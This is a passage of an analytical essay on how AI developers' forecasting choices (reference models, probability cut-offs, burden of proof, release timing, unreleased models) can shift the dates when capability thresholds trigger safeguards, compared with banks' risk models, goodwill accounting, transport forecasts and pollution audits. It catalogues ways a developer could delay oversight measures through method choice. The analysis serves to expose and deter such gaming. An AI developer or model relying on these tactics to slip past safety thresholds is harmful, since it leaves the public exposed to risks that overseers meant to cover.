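Reference models are the AI systems whose scores an analyst uses to estimate the trend or to make comparisons. The running example starts from the model with the longest published horizon, whichever company built it. If the developer's own best model had a horizon of 6 hours on the same date, starting from that model would move the predicted crossing 131 days later.

A developer's safeguards apply to its own models, which is a good reason to base its forecast on them. But they give it fewer data points, and a developer that is behind can catch up quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work. Some developers have no record of their own on this metric. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample of 62 has a METR horizon. Outsiders also struggle to relate horizons to computing power, because only seven of the 62 models have public figures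 for both.

A single unusual model can also change the result. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee argues that the measurement is too noisy to show whether the apparent acceleration was real. A developer could have excluded Opus 4.6 for that reason and started from GPT-5.2, which would have put the crossing about 70 days later.

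Some analysts exclude models whose horizons are above a fixed limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business that extrapolates METR's trend to the same 167-hour mark, leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours and attributes the rule to METR. The rule reflects the 16-hour limit of METR's older tasks, but it removes high readings and keeps low ones. If a model's true horizon is exactly 16 hours and the measurement error is up to a factor of two either way, 95% of the time, half of the possible readings are above 16 hours and the rule discards them. The remaining readings average about 12 hours, so forecasts that start from them are 53 days late on average.

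In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it when, for at least three months, its models improve at least five times as fast as an earlier trend. The authors measure this with a slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by a baseline rate. They use each company's own models because the threshold concerns a company's AI speeding up that company's research, though they say the baseline could instead come from the best models in the industry.

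A test of the method on Anthropic's Mythos Preview used approximate scores read from a chart of Anthropic's version of the ECI. The slope ratio was 2.66 when measured from Opus 4.5, which was 134 days older and scored 16 points lower, and 3.29 when measured from Opus 4.6, which was 61 days older and scored 9 points lower. Both ratios are well below the threshold of five, but if the threshold had been three, the choice of predecessor would have decided whether Anthropic had crossed it. The proposed rule requires a gap of at least three months between the models, so Anthropic would have to measure from Opus 4.5.

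The company controls the dates used in the rule. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish that date, so the paper uses the release date instead. They warn that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview 45 days later with the same score, the slope ratio from Opus 4.5 would have been just under 2 instead of 2.66. Delays distort the ratio only if their length changes from one release to the next.

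Even a constant wait before release matters for a predicted crossing date. A trend fitted to release dates predicts when a company will release a model that crosses the threshold, but the model exists before then. If models spend 60 days inside the company before release, the crossing in the running example happens on 18 April 2027 instead of 17 June. The earlier date is the relevant one for a safeguard against theft of the weights.

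Unreleased models can also change the trend. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, it had scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. Anthropic had previously reported that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9, according to Infobae, because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. In the running example, if the developer had an unreleased model with a 24-hour horizon in February 2026, a forecast based on public models would be 131 days late, and nobody without access to the company's internal data could detect the error.

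## The choice of confidence level and burden of proof

In the running example, the predicted crossing date of 17 June 2027 is the median of a range of possible dates. If the developer starts its 180-day safeguard just in time for that date, the safeguard is as likely to be late as early. To reduce the chance of being late, the developer has to start earlier, so a forecast trigger needs a cut-off, which is the probability of crossing at which work begins.

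### A trigger needs a probability

With a cut-off p, the developer starts work on the first day t for which

P(crossing by day t + lead time) ≥ p

If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this gives

t = m + z × s − lead time

where z is −1.28 for a cut-off of 10%, 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. Suppose m is day 497 (counting from 5 February 2026), s is 150 days and the developer never revises the forecast. In the table, the average days late count an early safeguard as zero, and the average days early count a late one as zero.

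| Cut-off | Work starts | Safeguard ready | Average days late | Average days early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | day 125 (10 June 2026) | day 305 | 7 | 199 |
| 50% | day 317 (19 December 2026) | day 497 | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | day 509 (29 June 2027) | day 689 | 199 | 7 |

The cut-off is the chance that the safeguard will be late. With a cut-off of 90%, there is a 53% chance that models have already crossed the threshold when work begins.

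In practice, a developer would revise its forecast, at least to account for the time that has passed without models crossing the threshold. This revision alone moves the 50% trigger from day 317 to day 347. It moves the 90% trigger to about day 628, and there is an 81% chance that models cross the threshold before then.

The assumption of 150 days is plausible. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time implies a standard deviation of about 50 days, and its interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 implies another of about 120 days. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is roughly 130 days, not counting any error from the choice of curve.

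A developer can also delay the 10% trigger by claiming more precision. The trigger falls on day 221 if the forecast's standard deviation is 75 days, but two months before the forecast began if it is 300 days. Only the 50% trigger doesn't depend on the standard deviation.

Specialists find it hard to judge how wide a forecast should be. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A lognormal curve through her January percentiles gives that outcome a chance of about 1%. Faisal reports a time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra in November, which is close to Cotra's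 January 80th percentile but comes from a different set of tasks.

### Ruling out a crossing or showing one

When measurements are close to a threshold, the developer must also choose a burden of proof. It can apply safeguards unless it can rule out that the threshold has been crossed, or it can wait until someone has shown that it has. The first rule compares the threshold with the upper end of a confidence interval, and the second compares it with the lower end.

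METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon. Suppose a developer's threshold is 40 hours. The developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it acts at once under the first rule. Under the second rule, it waits until the lower end of the interval passes 40 hours. If horizons double every 131 days and the interval keeps its proportions, that takes another 293 days.

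The upper end would have passed 40 hours 60 days before the measurement, so the burden of proof is worth 353 days in all. The gap is the same at any threshold, because it depends only on the ratio between the two ends:

log₂(55 / 8.5) × 131 = 353 days

Poor tests widen the confidence interval. A developer that must act unless it can rule out a threshold crossing then has to act sooner, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. If the developer may instead wait for proof of a crossing, a wider interval delays action, and it can benefit from leaving its tests as they are. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR said of the interval for Opus 4.6, "We don't want to hide behind that. I think that's real uncertainty."

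METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on the standard of proof. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This assumes that someone would have noticed and reported it if the model had crossed the threshold.

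In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A plausible crossing requires action under the first rule but not the second. More evidence might not have settled the question, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

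### Waiting for significance

Requiring statistical significance puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks that models have crossed the threshold or that progress has sped up. When data are scarce, that burden can be almost impossible to meet. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but well within the confidence intervals. That is correct, but the test was weak because the lower end of the model's interval was 5.3 hours, more than a doubling below the estimate of 12 hours. A model could be five months ahead of a trend that doubles every 131 days and still not be significantly ahead of it.

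The same problem affects estimates of the pace of progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's speed-up had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose a developer's threshold is a doubled pace and the true ratio is 2.2. With a year of data and the same relative precision, an estimate of 2.2 would have an interval starting at about 1.7, so the developer could say that nobody had shown the threshold was crossed. If models arrive steadily and the earlier rate is known exactly, it would take about 22 months of data for the lower end of the interval to pass 2.

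A developer may also require a change to be "sustained", which delays action even when the measurements are precise. During a three-month wait, the time horizon grows by 61% if it doubles every 131 days, and by about 100% if it doubles every 89 days. The requirement therefore permits the most growth when progress is fastest. If the policy doesn't specify how long a change must last, the developer can decide after seeing the data. The developer could also restart the waiting period whenever an estimate changes. By Zvi's account, estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in six weeks.

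Both requirements protect against acting on a fluke, which is a real risk when one model can double the best measured horizon. But a developer can hire staff and order equipment after the first high reading, then stop if the next reading is low.

### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Weather forecasters have a standard way to choose a cut-off. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the event comes. Not acting costs nothing if the event doesn't come and L if it does, for an expected cost of p × L. It is therefore cheaper to act when

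p > C / L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss ratio (C/L) to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is 60/600, so the boy should cry wolf if he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

A developer usually has to build the safeguard eventually, so it is deciding when to start. In the earlier incentive model, each month of deferral saved it $20 million. If AI models cross the threshold before the safeguard is ready, each month of deferral also adds a month of exposure. Suppose each month of exposure causes $400 million of expected harm. The developer should then start once the chance that AI models will cross the threshold before the safeguard is ready exceeds 20/400, or 5%. In the running example, that happens on day 70, 16 April 2026.

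This calculation counts everyone's losses, most of which fall on people other than the developer. If the developer bears 10% of the harm, a month of exposure costs it $40 million, so its own cut-off is 20/40, or 50%. It starts work on day 317, eight months later than the public would want. If it bears less than 5%, its cut-off is above 100%, and it will not start whatever the forecast.

The developer and the public can agree on every probability and still want safeguards to start on different dates. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would reduce this disagreement, but a better forecast wouldn't resolve it.

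The harm figure is invented, and nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe well. Halving the figure raises the public's cut-off to 10% and delays the start of safeguards from day 70 to day 125. A developer can get that delay by doubting how large the harm would be, without changing the capability forecast.

### The cost of false alarms

The standard objection to low cut-offs is that they cause false alarms. Roulston and Smith note that with a cut-off of 10%, as many as 90% of warnings could be false. A forecast trigger comes close to that 90% rate, because the probability usually rises gradually and work starts as soon as it reaches 10%.

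In most of these false alarms, models would still cross the threshold, but later. In the running example, the 10% cut-off makes the safeguard ready 199 days too soon on average, which costs about $130 million at $20 million a month. The whole cost is wasted only if models never cross the threshold, as would happen if progress followed an S-curve that levels off below it.

Many false alarms can still be cheaper than one miss. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the average expense over N forecasts as

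(hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) / N

Suppose acting on a warning costs $20 million, ignoring a correct one costs $400 million, and one warning in ten is correct. Acting on all ten costs $200 million, half as much as ignoring them all, even though nine of the responses are unnecessary.

False alarms do more damage if they lead people to ignore later warnings. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who comply with warnings falls as false alarms become more common. If that share equals the cut-off probability for issuing a warning, all forecast probabilities are equally common and acting costs little, the best cut-off is about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the cut-off reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because those users rarely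 respond anyway.

AI companies have already faced some of this distrust. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Such disputes are hard to settle, because the absence of harm can mean either that a precaution worked or that it was never needed.

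The argument from lost trust is weaker for a developer's own safeguards than for public warnings. If the rule binds the developer, work on the safeguards starts whether or not outsiders believe the forecast. But the developer might still lose patience and abandon the rule after paying for several safeguards far too early.

Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to users. A single published crossing date doesn't show which probability cut-off the developer chose. Publishing the whole distribution of dates would let a regulator apply a 5% cut-off even if the developer preferred 50%.

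Cut-offs fitted to past data can also shift when analysts re-estimate them. Policymakers set the cut-offs of financial-crisis models according to how much they mind each kind of error, but Sarlin and von Schweinitz, in *Optimizing policymakers’ loss functions in crisis prediction*, find these cut-offs unstable. AI developers have far fewer past crossings to learn from, so a cut-off based on a stated judgement of how bad each kind of error is would be easier to keep fixed.

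### The combined range

The table combines three cut-offs with three of METR's doubling times and two success rates. It uses starting horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, and keeps the threshold at 167 hours and the standard deviation at 150 days.

| Doubling time | Success rate | Mean crossing | Start at p = 10% | Start at p = 50% | Start at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
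| 88.6 days | 50% | day 337 | day −35 | day 157 | day 349 |
| 88.6 days | 80% | day 602 | day 230 | day 422 | day 614 |
| 131 days | 50% | day 497 | day 125 | day 317 | day 509 |
| 131 days | 80% | day 889 | day 517 | day 709 | day 901 |
| 207 days | 50% | day 786 | day 414 | day 606 | day 798 |
| 207 days | 80% | day 1,407 | day 1,035 | day 1,227 | day 1,419 |

The earliest start date, 1 January 2026, had passed before Anthropic released the model on which the forecast is based. The latest is 25 December 2029, almost four years later. Changing any one of the three choices from the middle case in the table moves the start date by 13 to 15 months.

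The standard deviation should probably be larger when the crossing is further away. If it stays at 30% of the time to crossing, the earliest start moves to day 27, in March 2026, and the latest to about day 1,771.

A developer could defend many of these choices individually but would struggle to defend some of them together. For example, a 90% cut-off is hard to reconcile with any serious threshold. Under the cost rule, that cut-off is right only if the harm from a month of exposure barely exceeds the cost of a month of the safeguard, and in that case the safeguard is hardly worth having.

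A threshold applies only at the success rate it was set for. A developer that chose 167 hours because it worried about models with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task can't switch to 80% success and keep the same number. With the example's starting horizons, the equivalent threshold at 80% success is 21 hours, and using it leaves the forecast date unchanged. A high success rate is also a poor standard for harms from attackers who can keep trying until they succeed.

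The 207-day doubling time comes from METR's older tasks, so it is a poor match for a 12-hour starting point measured on the newer ones.

Pairing a fast trend with a low cut-off, or a slow trend with a high one, partly counts the same uncertainty twice, because the spread of dates already allows for errors in the doubling time. Combining the trends first and applying the cut-off once is better, although the developer still chooses how to weight the trends. If the three doubling times get equal weight at 50% success, the 10% trigger falls on day 59 and the 90% trigger on day 688, compared with days −35 and 798 for the two pairings above.

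The best case for a late date concerns automated research, where a company might reasonably require 80% success on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and Naam argues that horizons at 80% success grew slowly inside the company. But the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that month, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in about seven months, which is some evidence against a doubling time as long as 207 days, even on real work.

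If the developer must keep the 50% success rate, use METR's January estimates and set its cut-off no higher than 50%, the latest start date is 25 August 2027. The range of start dates is still about 20 months wide.

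## What firms have done when they chose the model that governs them

A 20-month range of start dates matters only if developers use it to delay safeguards. AI developers have published too few forecasts to test this. But banks, listed companies, transport planners and factories have had similar freedom to choose their methods for years, and researchers have compared the resulting estimates with what happened.

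### Banks that rate their own borrowers

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They generally prefer to hold less of it. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could choose between fixed capital requirements and requirements based on its own models. These models estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs. Banks design the models, subject to supervisors' approval, and many banks have more than 100.

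Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, took advantage of the slow changeover to these rules. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. A company that borrowed from two banks could have one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but only one could save capital by reporting a low number.

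The main comparison uses 2008–2012 data from the 45 German banks that adopted the models. For the same company in the same year, banks reported default probabilities 22–29% lower when the estimate affected their capital. Averages across all loans show the same pattern.

| | Estimate had no effect on capital | Estimate set the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
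| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 1.9–2.6% | 2.1–3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted slightly more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

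The bias was largest where banks had the most to gain from it. Banks short of capital reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. The gap between estimated and actual default rates was also widest for the safest-looking borrowers, for whom a small cut in the estimate reduces the capital requirement most. Ordinary modelling error would not obviously produce this pattern.

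The bias came from new loans. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply to them. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. A supervisor could easily have noticed a bank lowering an old estimate, but a new loan has no earlier estimate to compare it with. Similarly, a developer that pushes back a published crossing date invites questions, but when it first forecasts a new threshold, there is no earlier date to check the forecast against.

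The study's weakest point is that a bank might produce this bias without deliberately lowering its risk estimates. A company tends to borrow from the bank that offers the best terms, which is often the bank whose model is most optimistic about that company. New loans would then come with low risk estimates even if every model were right on average, just as the latest of ten unbiased forecasts is usually too late. Behn and colleagues can't rule out this explanation. They think the interest rates are evidence against it, but they had to infer those rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They don't allege fraud, and they point out that the banks held too little capital whether or not anyone intended it.

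Supervisors had approved all of these models. They had hundreds to review, examined each one separately, and couldn't see the interest rates. The bias became clear only when the researchers pooled the estimates of all 45 banks.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison using syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower. Within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The effect was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. An earlier version of the paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that estimates across whole portfolios differed by as much as one percentage point, which is large given that estimates in the German data averaged around 2%.

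Disagreement within a syndicate doesn't show which bank is wrong, though. Banks with little capital also produced estimates that explained loan prices less well than those of other banks. The banks with little capital may have left out bad news or had worse models.

### Banks that measure their own trading risk

Banks also need capital against losses from trading. They calculate it from value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of trading days, such as one in twenty. The bank estimates VaR itself, and the estimate depends on how volatile it thinks its assets are, how closely it thinks they move together and which period of past data it uses. The capital requirement is

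capital charge = k × VaR

where the multiplier k depends on how often the bank's losses exceeded its VaR in the past year. A bank that reports too low a VaR saves capital now but risks a higher multiplier later. The rules therefore contain an automatic penalty for bad forecasts, which AI safety commitments lack.

The penalty did not prevent under-reporting. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. In the 2014 draft, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity led to three times as many such breaches. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, and *Is bank risk under-reported?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) observed that banks' estimates were therefore least informative when regulators most needed them.

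Turbulent markets can reduce a bank's equity and cause breaches at the same time, even if the bank reports its risk honestly. Begley and colleagues tried to separate this effect from deliberate under-reporting by using a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting jumps. Their results support their view that banks were trying to save capital, though they can't show what happened inside any one bank.

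Banks can lower their VaR by choosing which period of data to use, much as a forecaster chooses a fitting window. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2019), in *Risk Modelling*, found that using more historical data than the rules required allowed distressed banks to report lower or less accurate VaR. A longer history can dilute a recent rise in volatility, just as a trend fitted from 2019 dilutes a recent rise in the pace of AI progress. An outsider would have little reason to object, because using more data is usually a sign of careful work. Merrouche and colleagues also found that more elaborate modelling and more transparent reporting could accompany more accurate or more cautious estimates, so a complicated method isn't in itself evidence of manipulation.

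In the best-known example of a bank changing its model, JPMorgan Chase gave a new VaR model to the unit behind the "London Whale" trades in January 2012. The model roughly halved the unit's reported risk, and the trades later lost $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a Senate subcommittee staff report, examined the case. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, described a trading operation that "ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses, dodged oversight" (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

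According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, the bank changed how it measured risk to get around its own limits, with approval that went up to its chief executive. Managers also pressed traders to change how they calculated losses so as to understate them by about $660 million over several months. The bank had sent its regulator reports showing hundreds of breaches of its risk rules, but the regulator's officials had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One official agreed at a hearing that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

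The case shows that a firm can meet a limit by changing the measurement instead of the risk. Similarly, a developer could push back its predicted crossing date by switching to a method that gives a lower starting horizon, without changing its AI models. But the case is weak evidence of how often firms do this, because the Senate investigated only because the trades lost billions, and a bank that changes its model without a disaster gets much less attention. Banks also change models for ordinary reasons. JPMorgan later adopted at least its fourth model since January 2012 for the same positions, saying the change was for consistency and had an insignificant effect on average VaR, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*.

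### Putting off a write-down

Accounting offers a closer match to a forecast trigger, because managers' own forecasts determine when a company must recognise a loss. When one company buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts, the buyer records the difference as an asset called goodwill. Goodwill represents the profits the buyer expects from the purchase. If those profits become less likely, the buyer is supposed to take a write-down, which means reducing the recorded value of the goodwill and reporting the reduction as a loss.

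Until 2001, American companies also wrote goodwill down gradually every year. The accounting standard SFAS 142 then abolished the annual reduction and left only a periodic test, which Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, describe. For each part of the business that holds goodwill, managers follow two steps:

1. They estimate what the unit is worth and compare this with its value in the accounts. If the estimate is higher, the test ends and there is no loss.
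2. If the estimate is lower, they subtract the estimated value of the unit's other net assets. The remainder is what the goodwill is now worth, and the company writes off any amount recorded above that.

The first step depends on a forecast. Suppose managers value a unit with the standard formula for a cash flow that grows steadily forever:

V = F / (r − g)

Here F is next year's cash flow, g is the growth rate, and r is the discount rate, which converts future money into today's value. A hypothetical unit has $300 million of goodwill and $500 million of other net assets, so its value in the accounts is $800 million. Managers expect a cash flow of $50 million and use a discount rate of 10%.

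If they forecast growth of 3%, the unit is worth $714 million and fails the first step. The goodwill is then worth $214 million, and the company must report a loss of $86 million. If they forecast growth of 4%, the unit is worth $833 million and there is no loss. Keeping growth at 3% and lowering the discount rate to 9% has the same effect.

Suppose the managers choose 4%, and a year later the expected cash flow has fallen to $47.5 million. If they raise the growth forecast to 4.1%, the estimated value is $805 million, and they postpone the loss for another year. They can accept that a large enough fall in value would require a write-down and still avoid one by continuing to forecast that the value has not fallen that far.

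A developer with a forecast trigger would use the same method as the manager, but would choose a forecast of slow growth in AI capabilities instead of fast growth in profits. Nobody can show at the time that either forecast is wrong. Ramanna and Watts add that if profits don't grow as forecast, a manager can blame the wider economy, and a court would find it hard to prove otherwise.

The managers also decide which units receive the goodwill after a purchase. If they assign it to a unit already worth much more than its recorded value, that surplus can hide a later fall in the goodwill's value. They also estimate the value of the unit's other assets, some of which rarely trade.

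To find out how managers use these choices, Ramanna and Watts studied companies whose goodwill had probably lost value. They selected 124 cases from 2003 to 2006 in which a company's market value was below the recorded value of its equity at the end of two consecutive years. In 69% of these cases, the company wrote down no goodwill in the second year.

The managers may have known good news that investors did not. If so, the companies that avoided a write-down should have been more likely than those that took one to buy back their own shares, and their executives should have been more likely to buy shares for themselves. The table compares the two groups.

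| Share of companies | No write-down | Write-down |
|---|---|---|
| Bought back more shares than they issued | 24% | 24% |
| Insiders bought more shares than they sold | 22% | 18% |
| Annual report hard to read | 78% | 59% |
| Debt terms likely to depend on goodwill | 78% | 63% |
| Chief executive received a cash bonus | 57% | 39% |
| Listed on an exchange whose delisting rules depend on goodwill | 51% | 53% |

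The differences in share buying were not statistically significant. Among the 96 companies with complete data, share returns over the following year averaged 22.9% for those without a write-down and 17.2% for those with one, but this difference was not significant either. Companies were more likely to avoid a write-down when their debt terms or their chief executive's bonus gave them a reason to, but not when their stock market listing did. Chief executives who had held the job longer also wrote down less, perhaps because they were more likely to have made the purchase themselves.

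These results are only suggestive. The differences for debt terms and bonuses are significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.087 and p = 0.072). The study also treats a market value below a company's recorded value as evidence that goodwill has lost value, but accounting rules can create that gap for other reasons. Share purchases are an imperfect sign of private information, so some of the managers may have had good news after all.

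The delays also may not add up to much across the economy. Beatty, Liao and Weber (2025), in *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?*, compared the growth of goodwill with that of other acquired intangible assets from 2010 to 2020 and found no sign of runaway goodwill inflation. Troubled companies could still have postponed write-downs, since a loss postponed by a year or two can leave little trace in a decade of totals. With safeguards, the concern is the delay itself, even if it lasts only a year or two.

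### Optimism or strategy

Transport planners forecast demand before a government decides whether to build a railway or a road. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published 2005) compared forecasts with actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. The sample had 27 rail and 183 road projects, according to Steins (2005, *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%*).

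Planners overestimated passenger numbers for nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106%, so the typical railway carried less than half the passengers predicted. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions. On average, roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast.

It is disputed whether planners were too optimistic about demand or exaggerated it to win approval. The difference between rail and road forecasts suggests exaggeration, because natural optimism should have made the road forecasts too high as well. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that political causes played a larger role for rail than for road. They also found that forecasts did not become more accurate over 30 years, although planners making honest mistakes should have learned from them.

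Neither argument is decisive. Planners may be honestly more optimistic about a new railway than about another road, and they may learn little from their forecasts if they have moved to other work by the time a line opens. The sample also includes only completed projects, which can create a bias by itself. Suppose every proposed railway would carry 10,000 passengers a day, and half the forecasts are 15,000 and half are 5,000. The forecasts are right on average, but if a government builds only the lines with high forecasts, every completed railway will carry a third fewer passengers than predicted, even though no planner exaggerated.

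Executives can create the same kind of bias by choosing among their staff's honest safeguard forecasts, and comparing the published dates with the dates when thresholds were actually crossed would not reveal its cause. The transport studies are therefore good evidence that forecasts can be biased for decades towards what their sponsors want, but much weaker evidence of deliberate deception.

### Changing who pays the auditor

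The studies so far observed firms under existing rules. A two-year randomised field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence about cause and effect because it changed the rules. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked for some of the plants.

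Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant. The true share was 59%, according to a summary by the same researchers. False readings tended to fall just below the limit.

The new system made auditors report more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed. The plants then reduced their emissions, which matters more for safety because accurate reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the state's pollution regulator helped to approve the changes and had members on the study team. The trial therefore took place under an authority that could act on what auditors found.

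Because the trial changed several things at once, the overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed. A regulator that changed only who paid the auditors might achieve less. The auditors were also measuring something that already existed, so a second person could visit a plant and take another reading. Next year's AI models can't be measured yet. Someone checking a capability forecast can test its assumptions and rerun it with a different method, but must wait to see whether the date was right.

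Biased forecasts might cluster just outside the trigger for a safeguard, as the readings clustered just below the limit. If a developer must start work on a safeguard when the predicted crossing is 180 days away, and its forecasts keep putting the crossing 190 to 200 days away, readers have reason to suspect bias, even if each forecast is defensible on its own.

### What carries over to AI developers

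Together, these studies make it likely that some developers would choose forecasting methods to delay costly safeguards, but they don't show how many. Researchers often study industries where they already suspect a problem, so a list of such studies overstates how common the problem is.

They also don't show how large the delay would be. German banks understated default probabilities by 22–29%. If a developer understated the pace of AI progress by the same percentage, the predicted crossing date in the running example would move from 17 June 2027 to between 4 November 2027 and 6 January 2028. We have no reason to expect the same percentage, but a bias of this size would be easy to miss, because METR's published doubling times differ from each other by more than that.

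Bias is harder to detect when there are few developers. Behn and colleagues compared banks' estimates for thousands of companies, and they needed that many because any single estimate looked reasonable. AI developers forecast their own models against their own thresholds, so two developers rarely forecast the same event. But a regulator with five forecasts can examine each one much more closely than the German supervisors could examine hundreds of models. Close reading is a good way to find weak assumptions, but not to find a bias spread across many reasonable ones.

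A bank's default estimates are tested every year and its value-at-risk estimates every trading day, but an AI developer might cross only a few capability thresholds in a decade. This short record favours the developer, because there is less evidence to rule out forecasting methods and so it can defend a wider range of them. Honest developers have short records too, however, so a wrong forecast is weaker evidence about its author's motives in AI than in banking.

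Public benchmarks counteract this incentive. In the German data, the bias was weaker for the few companies that had an outside credit rating, and Behn and colleagues suggest that banks feared a supervisor would notice the discrepancy between their estimates and the ratings. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index could similarly discourage a developer from claiming that progress is slow. They are less useful when the threshold concerns an ability that nobody outside the company measures, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

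AI developers also have a motive to forecast an early crossing date, because it can help them raise capital. A bank gains nothing by telling investors that its borrowers are about to default. This difference weakens the comparison with banks, though less so for confidential forecasts.

The difference in penalties is the hardest to interpret. Banks under-reported their trading risk even though the rules raised the capital charge for repeated breaches, so weaker penalties in AI should make developers more tempted to delay safeguards. But developers also have less to gain at present, because very few published commitments use a forecast to trigger a safeguard. The German banks' estimates were reasonably accurate, or slightly too cautious, for loans where the estimates did not affect capital. Developers may be forecasting fairly honestly now for the same reason, and a good record now would be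 weak evidence that they will stay honest once predicting an early date costs them money.

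## Anthropic's test for accelerating AI progress in 2026

Anthropic provides the best-documented AI case in which the choice of method decided a result. In April 2026, the company compared the recent pace of improvement in its models with the earlier pace. Its safety policy set a threshold at twice the earlier pace. The recent pace was 1.86 times the earlier one when measured from one starting point and 4.28 times when measured from another. Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold, but in November it declared the threshold met.

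### Thresholds for the pace of progress

The threshold concerns automated AI research. If AI models speed up the work of building better models, those better models may speed it up further, and capabilities could advance faster than safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for this danger that refers to the pace of AI progress.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has crossed its threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It has also crossed it if both of the following hold:

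- Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
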